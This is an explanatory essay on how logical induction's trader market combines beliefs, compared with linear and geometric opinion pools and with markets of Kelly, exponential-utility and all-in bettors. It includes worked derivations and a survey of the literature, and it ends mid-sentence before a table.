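# How the Trader Market in Logical Induction Combines Beliefs, Compared with Linear and Geometric Pooling

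## Opinion pools, betting markets and logical induction

An opinion pool is a rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. Statisticians and philosophers have compared such rules since at least the 1960s, usually with a panel of experts in mind. For example, three scientists might give some climate event probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, while a government wants a single figure. A betting market also combines the views of people who disagree into one figure. If a ticket pays a dollar when some event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 35 cents, most observers will read the price as a probability of 35%.

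Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The probabilities are prices in a market where many computer programs trade. Whether a price is some kind of average of the programs' beliefs depends on what it means to average beliefs and on what exactly the programs contribute to the market.

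### Two ways to average

Two experts forecast the same coin toss. The first gives heads a probability of 60%, the second gives it 10%, and nobody has a reason to trust one more than the other.

The linear pool is the obvious move, a weighted arithmetic average. Each expert gets a weight, no weight is negative, the weights sum to 1, and for any event A the pooled probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

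where P₁(A) is the first expert's probability for A and w₁ is the first expert's weight. Equal weights here mean a half each, so heads comes to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. Tails comes to 65%, and the two add up to 100% with no further adjustment.

The geometric pool multiplies where the linear pool adds, and the weights become exponents. It works on the finest outcomes under consideration (here just heads and tails), and for each outcome ω

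P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × P₂(ω)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With a weight of one half each, heads gets √(0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.245 and tails gets √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. These add up to 0.845, and dividing both by 0.845 gives heads 29% and tails 71%. Geometric pooling is also commonly called logarithmic pooling because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

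The geometric pool gives 29% rather than 35% because it in effect takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. In odds, 60% is only a little better than even (1.5 to 1), while 10% is far below even (1 to 9), so the second expert has the stronger opinion and pulls the result further.

The arithmetic doesn't settle which figure is better. The main argument for the linear pool is that it gives the same probabilities whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives an example where the geometric pool does not. Two forecasters both give "no rain" 50%. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their forecasts geometrically over "rain" and "no rain" keeps "no rain" at 50%, but pooling over "heavy", "light" and "none" raises it to about 51.5%. Because the forecasters disagree about heavy and light rain,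 the geometric averages for those two outcomes add up to less than 50%, and rescaling all three averages to total 100% gives part of the shortfall to "no rain".

So whoever writes the list of questions can influence a geometric pool's answers. Dietrich and List report the relevant theorems in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). McConway proved in 1981 that a pool is immune to this influence exactly when its probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. With more than two outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet this condition and also keep any opinion that all the experts share.

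The main argument for the geometric pool is that it commutes with updating on shared evidence. The experts get the same result whether they update first and then pool, or pool first and then update the pooled probability. Suppose a witness glimpsed the coin and reports heads, and both experts agree that the witness would report heads 80% of the time if the coin landed heads and 40% of the time if it landed tails. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, then doubles each expert's odds on heads.

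| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 60% | 10% | 35% | 29% |
| Experts update, then pool | 75% | 18% | 47% | 45% |
| Pool first, then update | – | – | 52% | 45% |

Updating multiplies each expert's probability for an outcome by the same number, the likelihood of the evidence given that outcome. The geometric pool raises this number to the power w₁ for the first expert, w₂ for the second and so on, then multiplies the results together. Because the weights sum to 1, the product is the original number, so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

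Elkin and Pettigrew respond to the linear pool's mismatch, 47% against 52%, by arguing that the weights should change when evidence arrives, because the evidence bears on which expert was the better forecaster. The first expert gave the witness's report a 64% chance and the second gave it 44%. Under a theorem the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968, each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability that expert gave to the evidence, and the weights are then rescaled. Here the first expert's weight rises from 50% to about 59%, and the linear pool of the updated opinions becomes 52%, the same as pooling first. A linear pool is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule if its weights are updated this way. With fixed weights, it is consistent only when one expert holds all the weight or the experts happen to agree on the relevant probabilities.

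Elkin and Pettigrew point out that the theorems together imply that no pool can preserve unanimity, treat each event separately, commute with updating and also depend on more than one expert.

The two pools also differ in how they handle zeros. If the second expert gave heads 0% instead of 10%, the linear pool would give 30%, but the geometric pool would give zero whatever the first expert thought, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a paper about agents made up of smaller agents, counts this veto as an advantage, since it lets any member rule out an outcome it can't accept. But the veto can also leave the geometric pool undefined. If one expert gives heads 0% and the other gives tails 0%, both products are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to 100%. Dietrich and List therefore define the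 geometric pool only for experts who give every outcome a probability above zero.

Linear and geometric pools both leave a unanimous opinion unchanged, which matters when comparing them with a market. This is sensible if the experts all worked from the same information. But suppose two experts start at 50%, and separate evidence brings each of them to 90%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should end up above 90%. Dietrich and List recommend a multiplicative pool for such cases, which multiplies the probabilities and rescales without taking a root. Here it gives about 99%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) compares the linear and geometric pools with a Bayesian who treats other people's opinions as evidence and conditions on them. When everyone starts from a common prior, a linear pool can't match the Bayesian's answer except in trivial cases, while a geometric pool can in some nontrivial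 ones.

### The trouble with theorems

All of this assumes that each expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability: none is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and the probability of a compound claim is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it holds. The best-known argument for coherence treats a probability as a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of somebody who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation. That person should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the person spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the argument concludes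 that a rational person's probabilities shouldn't allow one.

Coherence is a reasonable demand on beliefs about coins and weather, but it is far too strict for mathematics. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must consider B at least as probable as A, since B is true in every possibility where A is true. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, as does any other statement. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning forces its probability to zero. Somebody who hasn't worked out the digit would naturally say 10%, but coherence rules that out. The general problem is called logical omniscience, which means that a coherent reasoner must already be certain of every theorem, including those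 nobody has proved. The British mathematician I. J. Good had noticed it by 1950.

Pooling doesn't solve this problem. If the experts are coherent, they all give every theorem a probability of 1, and so does any linear or geometric average of them. If they aren't, we can still average their guesses about the digit, but the algebraic results above all assume coherent inputs, and the averaged guesses about related claims may contradict one another.

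The Dutch book argument fails here because a bookie who has computed the digit can win money from a reasoner who says 10% and hasn't had time to do the arithmetic. Never losing to any bookie would require omniscience. Several people had proposed requiring B to be at least as probable as A only once someone has proved that A implies B, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues instead relax the Dutch book argument. They consider only bookies whose betting strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast, and they require only that no such bookie win without limit.

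Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a practical example of the problem, in which a program that can read another program's source code has to decide whether to cooperate with it. What the other program will do is a logical fact, fixed by its code, but the first program may not have time to find a proof. A degree of confidence could help it decide before a proof is found.

### A market in sentences

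Traders buy and sell shares in sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays a dollar if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price, from zero to one dollar, is treated as the probability that the sentence is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with a price for every sentence. The definition includes no buyers or sellers, and it allows absurd prices. One can picture a single market maker who must buy or sell as many shares as anyone likes at the day's listed price. Traders deal only with this market maker, whereas on an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller.

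A deductive process is a procedure that establishes a finite set of sentences each day and never takes one back. In the standard example, the sentences established by day n are all the theorems that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in at most n characters. Another example might be a public database where mathematicians submit computer-checked proofs.

The theory values a share in a sentence that has not yet been settled by considering every plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not" and the rest) and makes every sentence released so far true. This standard is lenient enough that, early on, the digit of π is a 7 in some plausible worlds, a 3 in others, and even both in some, because no connective links "the digit is 7" with "the digit is 3" and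 the deductive process may not yet have released a sentence that rules out the combination. The deductive process eliminates such worlds as it releases more sentences.

A trader is a rule that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day, using any prices up to and including that day's. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a day on which "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. One trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays $3.60 for the shares it buys and receives $1.13 for those it sells, a net payment of $2.47. Each share it bought pays it a dollar if "1+1=2" proves true, and it owes a dollar on each share it sold if that share's sentence proves true.

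Under this definition, a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so the trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at one exact price. This continuity guarantees that the algorithm can always find prices to post. Traders also don't have to state probabilities. A trader's orders may reflect an opinion about Goldbach's conjecture, or they may follow a rule that involves no opinion.

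The last term to define is exploitation. Suppose a market keeps the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose also that the deductive process first releases "1+1=2" on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and by day 99 the trader is down $49.50 in those worlds. The release on day 100 rules them out. The trader now holds 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100 in every remaining plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $50 while its possible gains grow without limit.

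That is the general pattern. Take a trader's net worth on every day and in every world that was plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ denotes the trades made on day i, including cash, and W(…) is the total value of all the trades if W is the true world. The trader exploits the market if this set of numbers has a lower bound but no upper bound. If "1+1=2" is replaced with a sentence that the deductive process never settles, the same daily purchase at 50 cents no longer exploits the market, because on every day some plausible world remains in which the trader has lost all the money it spent.

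Because shares are valued by plausible worlds, a trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that can't be proved individually, although it can be proved that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process has released the "at least one" sentence, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even though the deductive process will never show which sentence is true.

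A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if its orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n (n² steps, say, or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ). A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. The choice of polynomial time is partly a convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

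The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, even though its prices have to hold up against all of the infinitely many efficient traders. The proof gives an explicit algorithm, LIA, which each day chooses prices that leave a combination of the traders with almost nothing to gain. Any prices that meet the criterion converge, become coherent in the limit, and often come to favour true sentences long before the deductive process reaches them. The criterion does not guarantee that the prices can be computed quickly, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

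A pool takes probabilities and weights as inputs, while a market takes orders, whose size in a betting market depends on the bettors' wealth. Suppose the two experts from the coin toss bet on their probabilities of 60% and 10% instead of reporting them. Does the price of a share in heads end up at 35 cents, 29 cents or somewhere else? And when do a pool and a market give the same number?

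## A market of Kelly bettors, which acts as a linear pool

The two experts need a rule for how much to bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyzed a market in which everyone follows the rule that John Kelly published in 1956. The price in this market is exactly a linear pool of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their method "bears heavy resemblance" to this work, and they describe logical induction as extending it from ordinary events to every sentence of a formal language.

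### The Kelly stake

Suppose the first expert has $100 and thinks heads is 60% likely, and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 35 cents. The expert expects each dollar spent on tickets to return $1.71 on average, so if they only wanted to maximise expected wealth, they would spend the whole $100. But one tails would then leave them with nothing, and over many such bets the chance of going broke approaches certainty. Always betting the same small sum avoids ruin, but the winnings never compound.

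Kelly's answer is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a Kelly bettor never stakes everything. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add, so a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm each time also maximises the long-run growth rate.

Write w for the bettor's wealth, p for their probability of heads, m for the price of a ticket and q for the number of tickets they buy. They end up with w + (1 − m)q after heads and w − mq after tails, so they choose q to maximise

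p ln(w + (1 − m)q) + (1 − p) ln(w − mq)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero, which means that

p(1 − m) / (w + (1 − m)q) = (1 − p)m / (w − mq)

Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in q gives

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

A bettor buys tickets when their probability is above the price. When it is below the price, q is negative and the bettor sells tickets, which amounts to betting on tails. At 35 cents the first expert buys about 110 tickets for $38.46. At a given price, the order size is proportional to the bettor's wealth and to the gap between their probability and the price.

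### The price that balances the orders

Beygelzimer and colleagues imagine an auctioneer who finds the price at which purchases equal sales and who takes no profit. At that price all the orders add up to zero. Every order has the same denominator, m(1 − m), so it drops out:

w₁(p₁ − m) + w₂(p₂ − m) + … + wₙ(pₙ − m) = 0

Solving for m gives

m = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The market price is the linear pool of the bettors' beliefs, with each bettor weighted by their share of the money in the market. If the two experts have $100 each, the price is 35 cents. The first buys about 110 tickets, and the second, who thinks heads is 10% likely, sells the same number and puts $71.43 at risk. At 40 cents, the second would want to sell 125 tickets and the first would want to buy only about 83, so the auctioneer would have to lower the price.

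*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses a shorter argument that works for any number of outcomes. A Kelly bettor can divide all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The first expert puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and the second puts $10 on heads and $90 on tails. Together they put $70 of their $200, or 35%, on heads. These bets are equivalent to the stakes above because a heads ticket and a tails ticket together always pay a dollar, so holding both is as good as holding cash.

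The derivation assumes that the bettors are price takers, meaning that they ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. This is reasonable with many bettors but not very realistic with two, since the first expert could push the price down by asking for fewer tickets. The derivation also assumes that bettors don't update their beliefs when they see the price, so the first expert doesn't treat another bettor's willingness to sell as evidence.

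### Wealth moves the way trust should

With the Kelly order, a bettor's wealth w becomes w × p/m after heads and w × (1 − p)/(1 − m) after tails. So each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it.

| | First bettor (60%) | Second bettor (10%) | Price of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $100 | 35% |
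| If the first toss is heads | $171.43 | $28.57 | 53% |
| If the first toss is tails | $61.54 | $138.46 | 25% |

Neither bettor has changed their mind about the coin. The price after heads is 37/70, about 53%, only because the first bettor now has six times as much money as the second.

An observer who doesn't bet might think that one of the two experts is right about the coin, but have no idea which, and so give each a 50% chance. The first expert gave heads six times the probability that the second did, so after seeing heads the observer's trust, by Bayes' rule, is 6/7 in the first expert and 1/7 in the second. These are also the two bettors' shares of the $200. The observer's probability for another heads is 6/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 10%, which is again 37/70. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, for any number of bettors, the price for each round is the forecast of a Bayesian whose initial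 trust in each bettor equals that bettor's share of the starting money.

This is the same adjustment of weights that Raiffa's theorem requires of a linear pool when evidence arrives. A statistician running a linear pool has to make the adjustment separately, while in the Kelly market the payouts make it automatically, as long as someone has bet on the evidence. If a witness reports seeing heads and nobody had bet on what the witness would say, no money changes hands and the weights stay the same.

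The Kelly order has another convenient property, which is that several bettors can be merged into one. If we add up two bettors' orders at any price m, we get

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − (w₁ + w₂)m) / (m(1 − m))

which is the order of a single Kelly bettor who has both fortunes and whose probability is the wealth-weighted average of the two. Say an outside bookie offers both experts even odds. The first stakes $20 on heads and the second stakes $80 on tails, so between them they have a net $60 on tails. A single bettor with $200 and a probability of 35% would also stake $60 on tails. The bookie has no way of telling from the money whether there are two people on the other side or one.

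After heads, the pair have $120 and $20, and their average probability has risen from 35% to 37/70, so the single bettor must move to 37/70 too to keep imitating them. A Bayesian who started with equal trust in the two experts would make the same update. Conversely, we can think of any Bayesian with several hypotheses as a group of Kelly bettors, one for each hypothesis, where each bettor's share of the money is the Bayesian's trust in that hypothesis.

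Under most betting rules, two experts can't be merged into one bettor this way. If each expert staked everything on the side they thought likelier, their two $100 bets would cancel out, whereas a merged bettor who gave heads a 35% chance would put $200 on tails. Merging also fails if the bookie takes a cut, because the two experts pay it on both bets, while a single bettor pays it only on the net amount.

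### How far behind the best bettor the price can fall

The Bayesian reading is reassuring if one of the bettors is right about the coin. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds without any assumption about how the outcomes come about.

It uses log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability x to the thing that happened pays a penalty of ln(1/x), so heads costs the first expert 0.51 and the second 2.30. Let L be the total penalty on the market's prices after some number of rounds, and Lᵢ the total penalty on the forecasts of bettor i. In each round, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by their probability for the outcome divided by the market's, and the logarithm of that ratio is the market's penalty for the round minus the bettor's. A bettor who started with a share wᵢ of the money therefore now has a share of

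wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

Nobody can have more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

This holds for every bettor, and so for the best one. If two bettors start with equal money, the market's total penalty is at most ln 2, about 0.69, above the better one's. If the coin lands heads twice, the market's total penalty is 1.69 and the first expert's is 1.02, a gap of 0.67, and the first expert owns 97% of the money.

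Learning theorists call this gap regret. The bound is strong because it doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 100 bettors who start with equal shares, the gap never exceeds 4.6, even if an adversary who knows all the forecasts picks the outcomes. The proof still works with infinitely many bettors, such as one for every computable predictor, as long as their starting shares sum to 1.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated the market. They created 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth, gave each a fixed probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and had them bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 50%. The price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the wealthiest bettors were those with probabilities near two-thirds. A plot of wealth against belief matched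 the curve that a Bayesian who initially considered all probabilities equally likely would have after seeing those 15 rounds. The mean of that curve is 11/17, about 65%, and the price was approximately the same, even though no bettor had changed its probability.

### Betting less than Kelly recommends

Many gamblers who know Kelly's rule stake only some fraction λ of what it recommends, say a half or a quarter, because the full stake makes for a wild ride. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a neater reason. Staking λ times the Kelly amount is identical to staking the full Kelly amount with a probability of

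λp + (1 − λ)m

which is a linear pool of the bettor's own opinion and the market price. A fractional Kelly bettor acts like somebody who gives the market some credit. If a bettor's opinion rests on 20 tosses and they think the market has seen the equivalent of 80, then λ should be 0.2.

In a market of such bettors, the price is still a weighted arithmetic mean, and each weight is proportional to λ times wealth. If the second expert halves their stake and the first doesn't, the price rises from 35 cents to 43, because the second expert's $100 counts as $50.

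Wealth then shifts more slowly than Bayes' rule would shift trust. When Beygelzimer and colleagues reran their simulation with λ = 0.2 for every bettor, the price kept swinging long after the observed frequency had settled near 50%. The price closely followed a discounted frequency in which each round counted 0.96 times as much as the next, so an outcome from 17 rounds back had about half the weight of the latest one. They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the data. At the end of the 150 rounds, the event had happened 69 times, and wealth was spread much more evenly among the bettors than a Bayesian's trust would have been.

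In theory, a bettor should defer to the market completely. If everybody is rational and knows that everybody else is, the price already reflects at least as much information as any one person has, so nobody has a reason to trade. People trade anyway, but Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest, ProbabilitySports, where the plain average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. They suggest that bettors who don't know their own λ should learn it by treating themselves and the market as two experts and moving weight towards whichever has done better. With equal starting weights, the regret bound guarantees that a bettor who does this loses at most half their wealth.

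### When no bettor is right

The regret bound compares the price with the best bettor, so it is a weak guarantee if even the best bettor forecasts badly. Suppose the coin lands heads 35% of the time. The two experts, at 60% and 10%, are each off by 25 percentage points, and their errors cancel to give a correct opening price of 35 cents. But the first expert ends up with all the money, and the price goes to 60 cents.

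The reason is that log loss penalizes the two errors differently. On average, the first expert's penalty per toss is 0.13 higher than it would be for someone who knew the true frequency. The second expert's is 0.23 higher, because heads comes up fairly often and the penalty for having given it only 10% is large. This average extra penalty is called the relative entropy between the truth and the belief. The difference of 0.1 per toss is small compared with the random variation between tosses, so it can take several hundred tosses to show, but it keeps accumulating in the first expert's favour.

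Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) proved the general result in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. When Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a constant probability, the bettor whose belief has the lowest relative entropy to the true probability almost surely ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to that bettor's belief. In their main example, one bettor believes 30% and the other 80%, and the second wins if the true probability is above about 56%. If the true probability is 60%, the price therefore converges to 80 cents.

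So a Kelly market is a linear pool in every round, but in the long run it stops averaging, because weight shifts to one bettor until that bettor has all of it. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all wrong likewise ends up putting all their trust in one of them. In the simulation with 100 bettors, this concentration of weight did little harm because somebody's belief was bound to be near 50%. With two bettors, a linear pool with weights fixed at one half each would have kept giving the correct 35%.

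Fractional Kelly betting can stop one bettor from ending up with all the money. Kets and colleagues simulated their two bettors for 100,000 rounds with a true probability of 60%. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both kept a substantial share of the money and the average price was near 60 cents. *Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) explains why. When the 80% bettor has nearly all the money, the price is close to 80 cents. The other bettor's small stakes amount to full Kelly betting on a probability close to the market price, here just under 80%. That is closer to the truth than the leader's probability, so the other bettor starts to win money back. The reverse happens when the 30% bettor is ahead. Both keep a share of the money in the long run only if the true probability lies between their beliefs and the less accurate bettor stakes a small enough fraction of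 the Kelly amount.

Kets and colleagues concluded from simulations that the average price in such a market equals the true probability. Bottazzi and Giachini reran the experiment a million times with different true probabilities and found a gap between the two for many of them. They argue that the original confidence intervals were too wide to show it. They prove that the gap vanishes as the fraction of the Kelly amount that bettors stake shrinks to zero. But bettors who stake only 1% of that amount would have to be far more cautious than almost anyone economists have tested, and the gap is much larger at a half or a quarter. In one of their examples, the true probability is 20%, the two bettors believe 10% and 32%, and both survive. The price averages about 32%, which is further from the truth in percentage points than the 10% belief. Measured by relative entropy, though, the average price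 is always closer to the truth than either bettor's belief.

Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that the market price can be more accurate when traders take it into account. Their model is broader, with people who save and consume as well as bet, and traders form beliefs by mixing a fixed opinion of their own with the market's. In one simulation the opinions are 40% and 70% and the truth is 50%. If the traders ignore the market, the one at 40% ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price is as inaccurate as that trader's opinion. If they give their own opinions a weight of 0.2, both survive and the price is more accurate than either opinion. At a weight of 0.001, the price stays within a narrow band around 50%.

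The bettors must keep some weight on their own opinions, though. Bottazzi and Giachini consider two bettors, one of whom starts with an opinion and then always adopts the last price as their belief. The price drifts all the way to the other bettor's belief, even if the first bettor knew the true probability at the start.

All these results depend on how people bet. In the Kelly market, the more accurate bettor wins. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) show in *Betting, Selection, and Luck* that under more general betting rules, in some cases one of two bettors is certain to end up with all the wealth, but early outcomes determine which one. These cases are most common when the bettors take more risk than Kelly recommends.

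So far the bettors have had fixed opinions. Easley and colleagues study which bettors survive when they can learn. They measure a bettor's regret against the best fixed way of dividing money among the outcomes, chosen with hindsight, and prove that a bettor survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Some well-known learning methods have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their average regret per round goes to zero. A bettor who uses one will still lose everything to a Bayesian who started with a short list of hypotheses that included the truth. But if the truth isn't on the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the other learner takes all the money. If a bettor who used one of these methods to learn the coin's frequency joined our two experts, the newcomer would eventually bankrupt both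 of them, and the price would return to 35 cents.

Easley and colleagues also show that a Bayesian can do badly when the world changes, and so can the Kelly market, because its price is a Bayesian's forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time for 1,000 tosses, and then we swap it for one that lands heads 10% of the time. The second expert is right about the new coin but has almost no money left at the swap, and needs roughly 1,360 more tosses to have as much as the first. The price stays close to 60 cents until shortly before that. The regret bound still holds throughout, since neither expert has a good record over the whole sequence. Easley and colleagues propose a small correction to Bayes' rule that prevents the weight on any hypothesis from approaching zero. With it, regret stays bounded if the world doesn't change and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if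 it does.

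## The same beliefs under other betting rules, including one that gives a geometric pool

A Kelly market produces a linear pool because each bettor's order is proportional to the gap between their probability and the price. If the two experts keep their probabilities of 60% and 10% but follow a different betting rule, their orders may balance at another price.

### Bettors who ignore their own wealth

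A Kelly bettor with twice as much money bets twice as much. Economists often assume instead that people would make the same bet however much money they have, an assumption called constant absolute risk aversion. A bettor with exponential utility behaves this way, valuing a final wealth of y dollars at −e^(−y/t), where t is the bettor's risk tolerance in dollars. Somebody with a risk tolerance of $100 would just about accept a fair coin flip that pays $100 or costs $49.

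As before, p is the bettor's probability of heads, m is the price of a ticket and q is the number of tickets they buy. The bettor gains (1 − m)q after heads and loses mq after tails, so they choose q to maximise

−p e^(−(1 − m)q/t) − (1 − p) e^(mq/t)

The bettor's existing wealth would multiply both terms by the same factor, so it has no effect on the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives

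p(1 − m) e^(−(1 − m)q/t) = (1 − p)m e^(mq/t)

Collecting the exponentials on one side and taking logarithms gives

q = t × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]

The log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An exponential bettor's order is their risk tolerance times the log-odds of their belief minus the log-odds of the price, with the subtraction done first.

Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, derived this order and the price that follows from it. Write Lᵢ for the log-odds of bettor i and L for the log-odds of the price. The orders add up to zero when

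L = (t₁L₁ + t₂L₂ + … + tₙLₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking a geometric mean of odds, so the price is a geometric pool in which each bettor's weight is their share of the total risk tolerance. If the two experts have equal tolerances, the price of heads is 29 cents. With $100 of tolerance each, the first buys about 130 tickets from the second for $38, and the second stands to lose $92. Pennock and Wellman found that the price is also a geometric pool when there are three possible outcomes.

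As in the Kelly market, the group's combined orders match those of a single bettor, here an exponential bettor whose probability is the geometric pool and whose risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's. This market also has the geometric pool's veto. A bettor who is certain of tails wants to sell an unlimited number of heads tickets at any price above zero. If another bettor is certain of heads, no price balances the orders, and the geometric pool is undefined.

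Pennock and Wellman present their result as an answer to the statistician Simon French, who objected in 1985 that nobody could say what the weights in an opinion pool meant. Calling one expert twice as good as another, he wrote, is "a figure of speech, not an arithmetic statement". The weights in this market have a definite meaning, but it has little to do with expertise. If the second expert's tolerance were $300 instead of $100, the price would fall to 18 cents, even though that expert would know no more about the coin.

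The weights also don't adjust to the experts' track records. If the first toss lands heads, the first bettor wins $92 from the second. Both then place the same orders as before, so the next ticket costs 29 cents again, whereas the Kelly price would have risen to 53 cents. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the price's log loss exceeds the first expert's by an average of 0.21 per toss. On average, the total gap exceeds 0.69 after four tosses and keeps growing. A Kelly market's total log loss can never exceed that of the better of two equally rich bettors by more than 0.69.

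The Kelly price is the forecast of a Bayesian who is unsure which expert is right. A Bayesian who was certain that the coin lands heads 29% of the time would forecast the exponential price, and would learn nothing from the tosses. The exponential model also lets the losing bettor go into unlimited debt, which no real market would allow.

### Bettors who stake everything

A bettor who cares only about expected wealth puts all their money on heads if the price is below their probability, and all of it on tails if the price is above it. If each expert has $100, the first bets it all on heads and the second bets it all on tails. Half the money is on heads, so the price is 50 cents, which matches neither the linear nor the geometric pool.

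The price would also be 50 cents if the experts' probabilities were 51% and 49%, or 99% and 1%. If both are below 50%, the price equals the higher one. Suppose they are 30% and 10%. At a price of 30 cents, the first expert is indifferent between heads and tails and can put $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while the second puts all $100 on tails. Then $60 of the $200 is on heads, which is the 30% that the price requires. The second expert's probability could be anything below 30% without changing the price. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who in 1959 proposed this kind of market as a way to combine opinions, called such results pathological.

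Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, worked out the general rule for bettors who have equal money and stake all of it. The price settles where it equals the fraction of bettors backing the event. In their example, five bettors give an event 90%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 30%. Two back it and three bet against it, so the price is 40 cents, while Kelly bettors would have set it at the average, 52 cents. They prove that the price is above 50 cents exactly when a majority of the bettors think the event more likely than not, so the market is in effect a vote in which a bettor at 90% counts no more than one at 60%.

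These oddities come from combining a limited budget with a rule that always spends all of it. A bettor following such a rule switches from betting everything on heads to betting everything on tails as the price of heads rises past the bettor's probability. The continuity condition on logical induction's traders rules out this jump. Pennock and Wellman attribute the oddities to the bettors' limited budgets, and *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) likewise warns that such limits can make prices jump and cast doubt on whether they reflect any useful aggregation. But Kelly bettors have limited budgets too, and their price is well behaved.

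Wealth shifts abruptly, like the orders. A single toss bankrupts one of the two experts, so the next ticket's price is the other expert's probability.

### Between the two extremes

Exponential bettors and bettors who stake everything lie at opposite ends of a range, with Kelly bettors in the middle. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Millin, Geras and Storkey, 2012) studies bettors who scale their bets with their wealth but differ in caution. Relative risk aversion, η, measures this caution. Kelly bettors have η = 1, and a higher η means smaller bets.

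If everyone has the same η, the price is a kind of power mean. Raise each bettor's probability for an outcome to the power 1/η, average the results with weights that depend on wealth, raise the average to the power η, and rescale so that the outcomes sum to 1. With η = 1 this is the linear pool. As η grows, the price approaches the geometric pool, and as η shrinks to zero the bettors come to stake everything. For the two experts with $100 each, the prices are:

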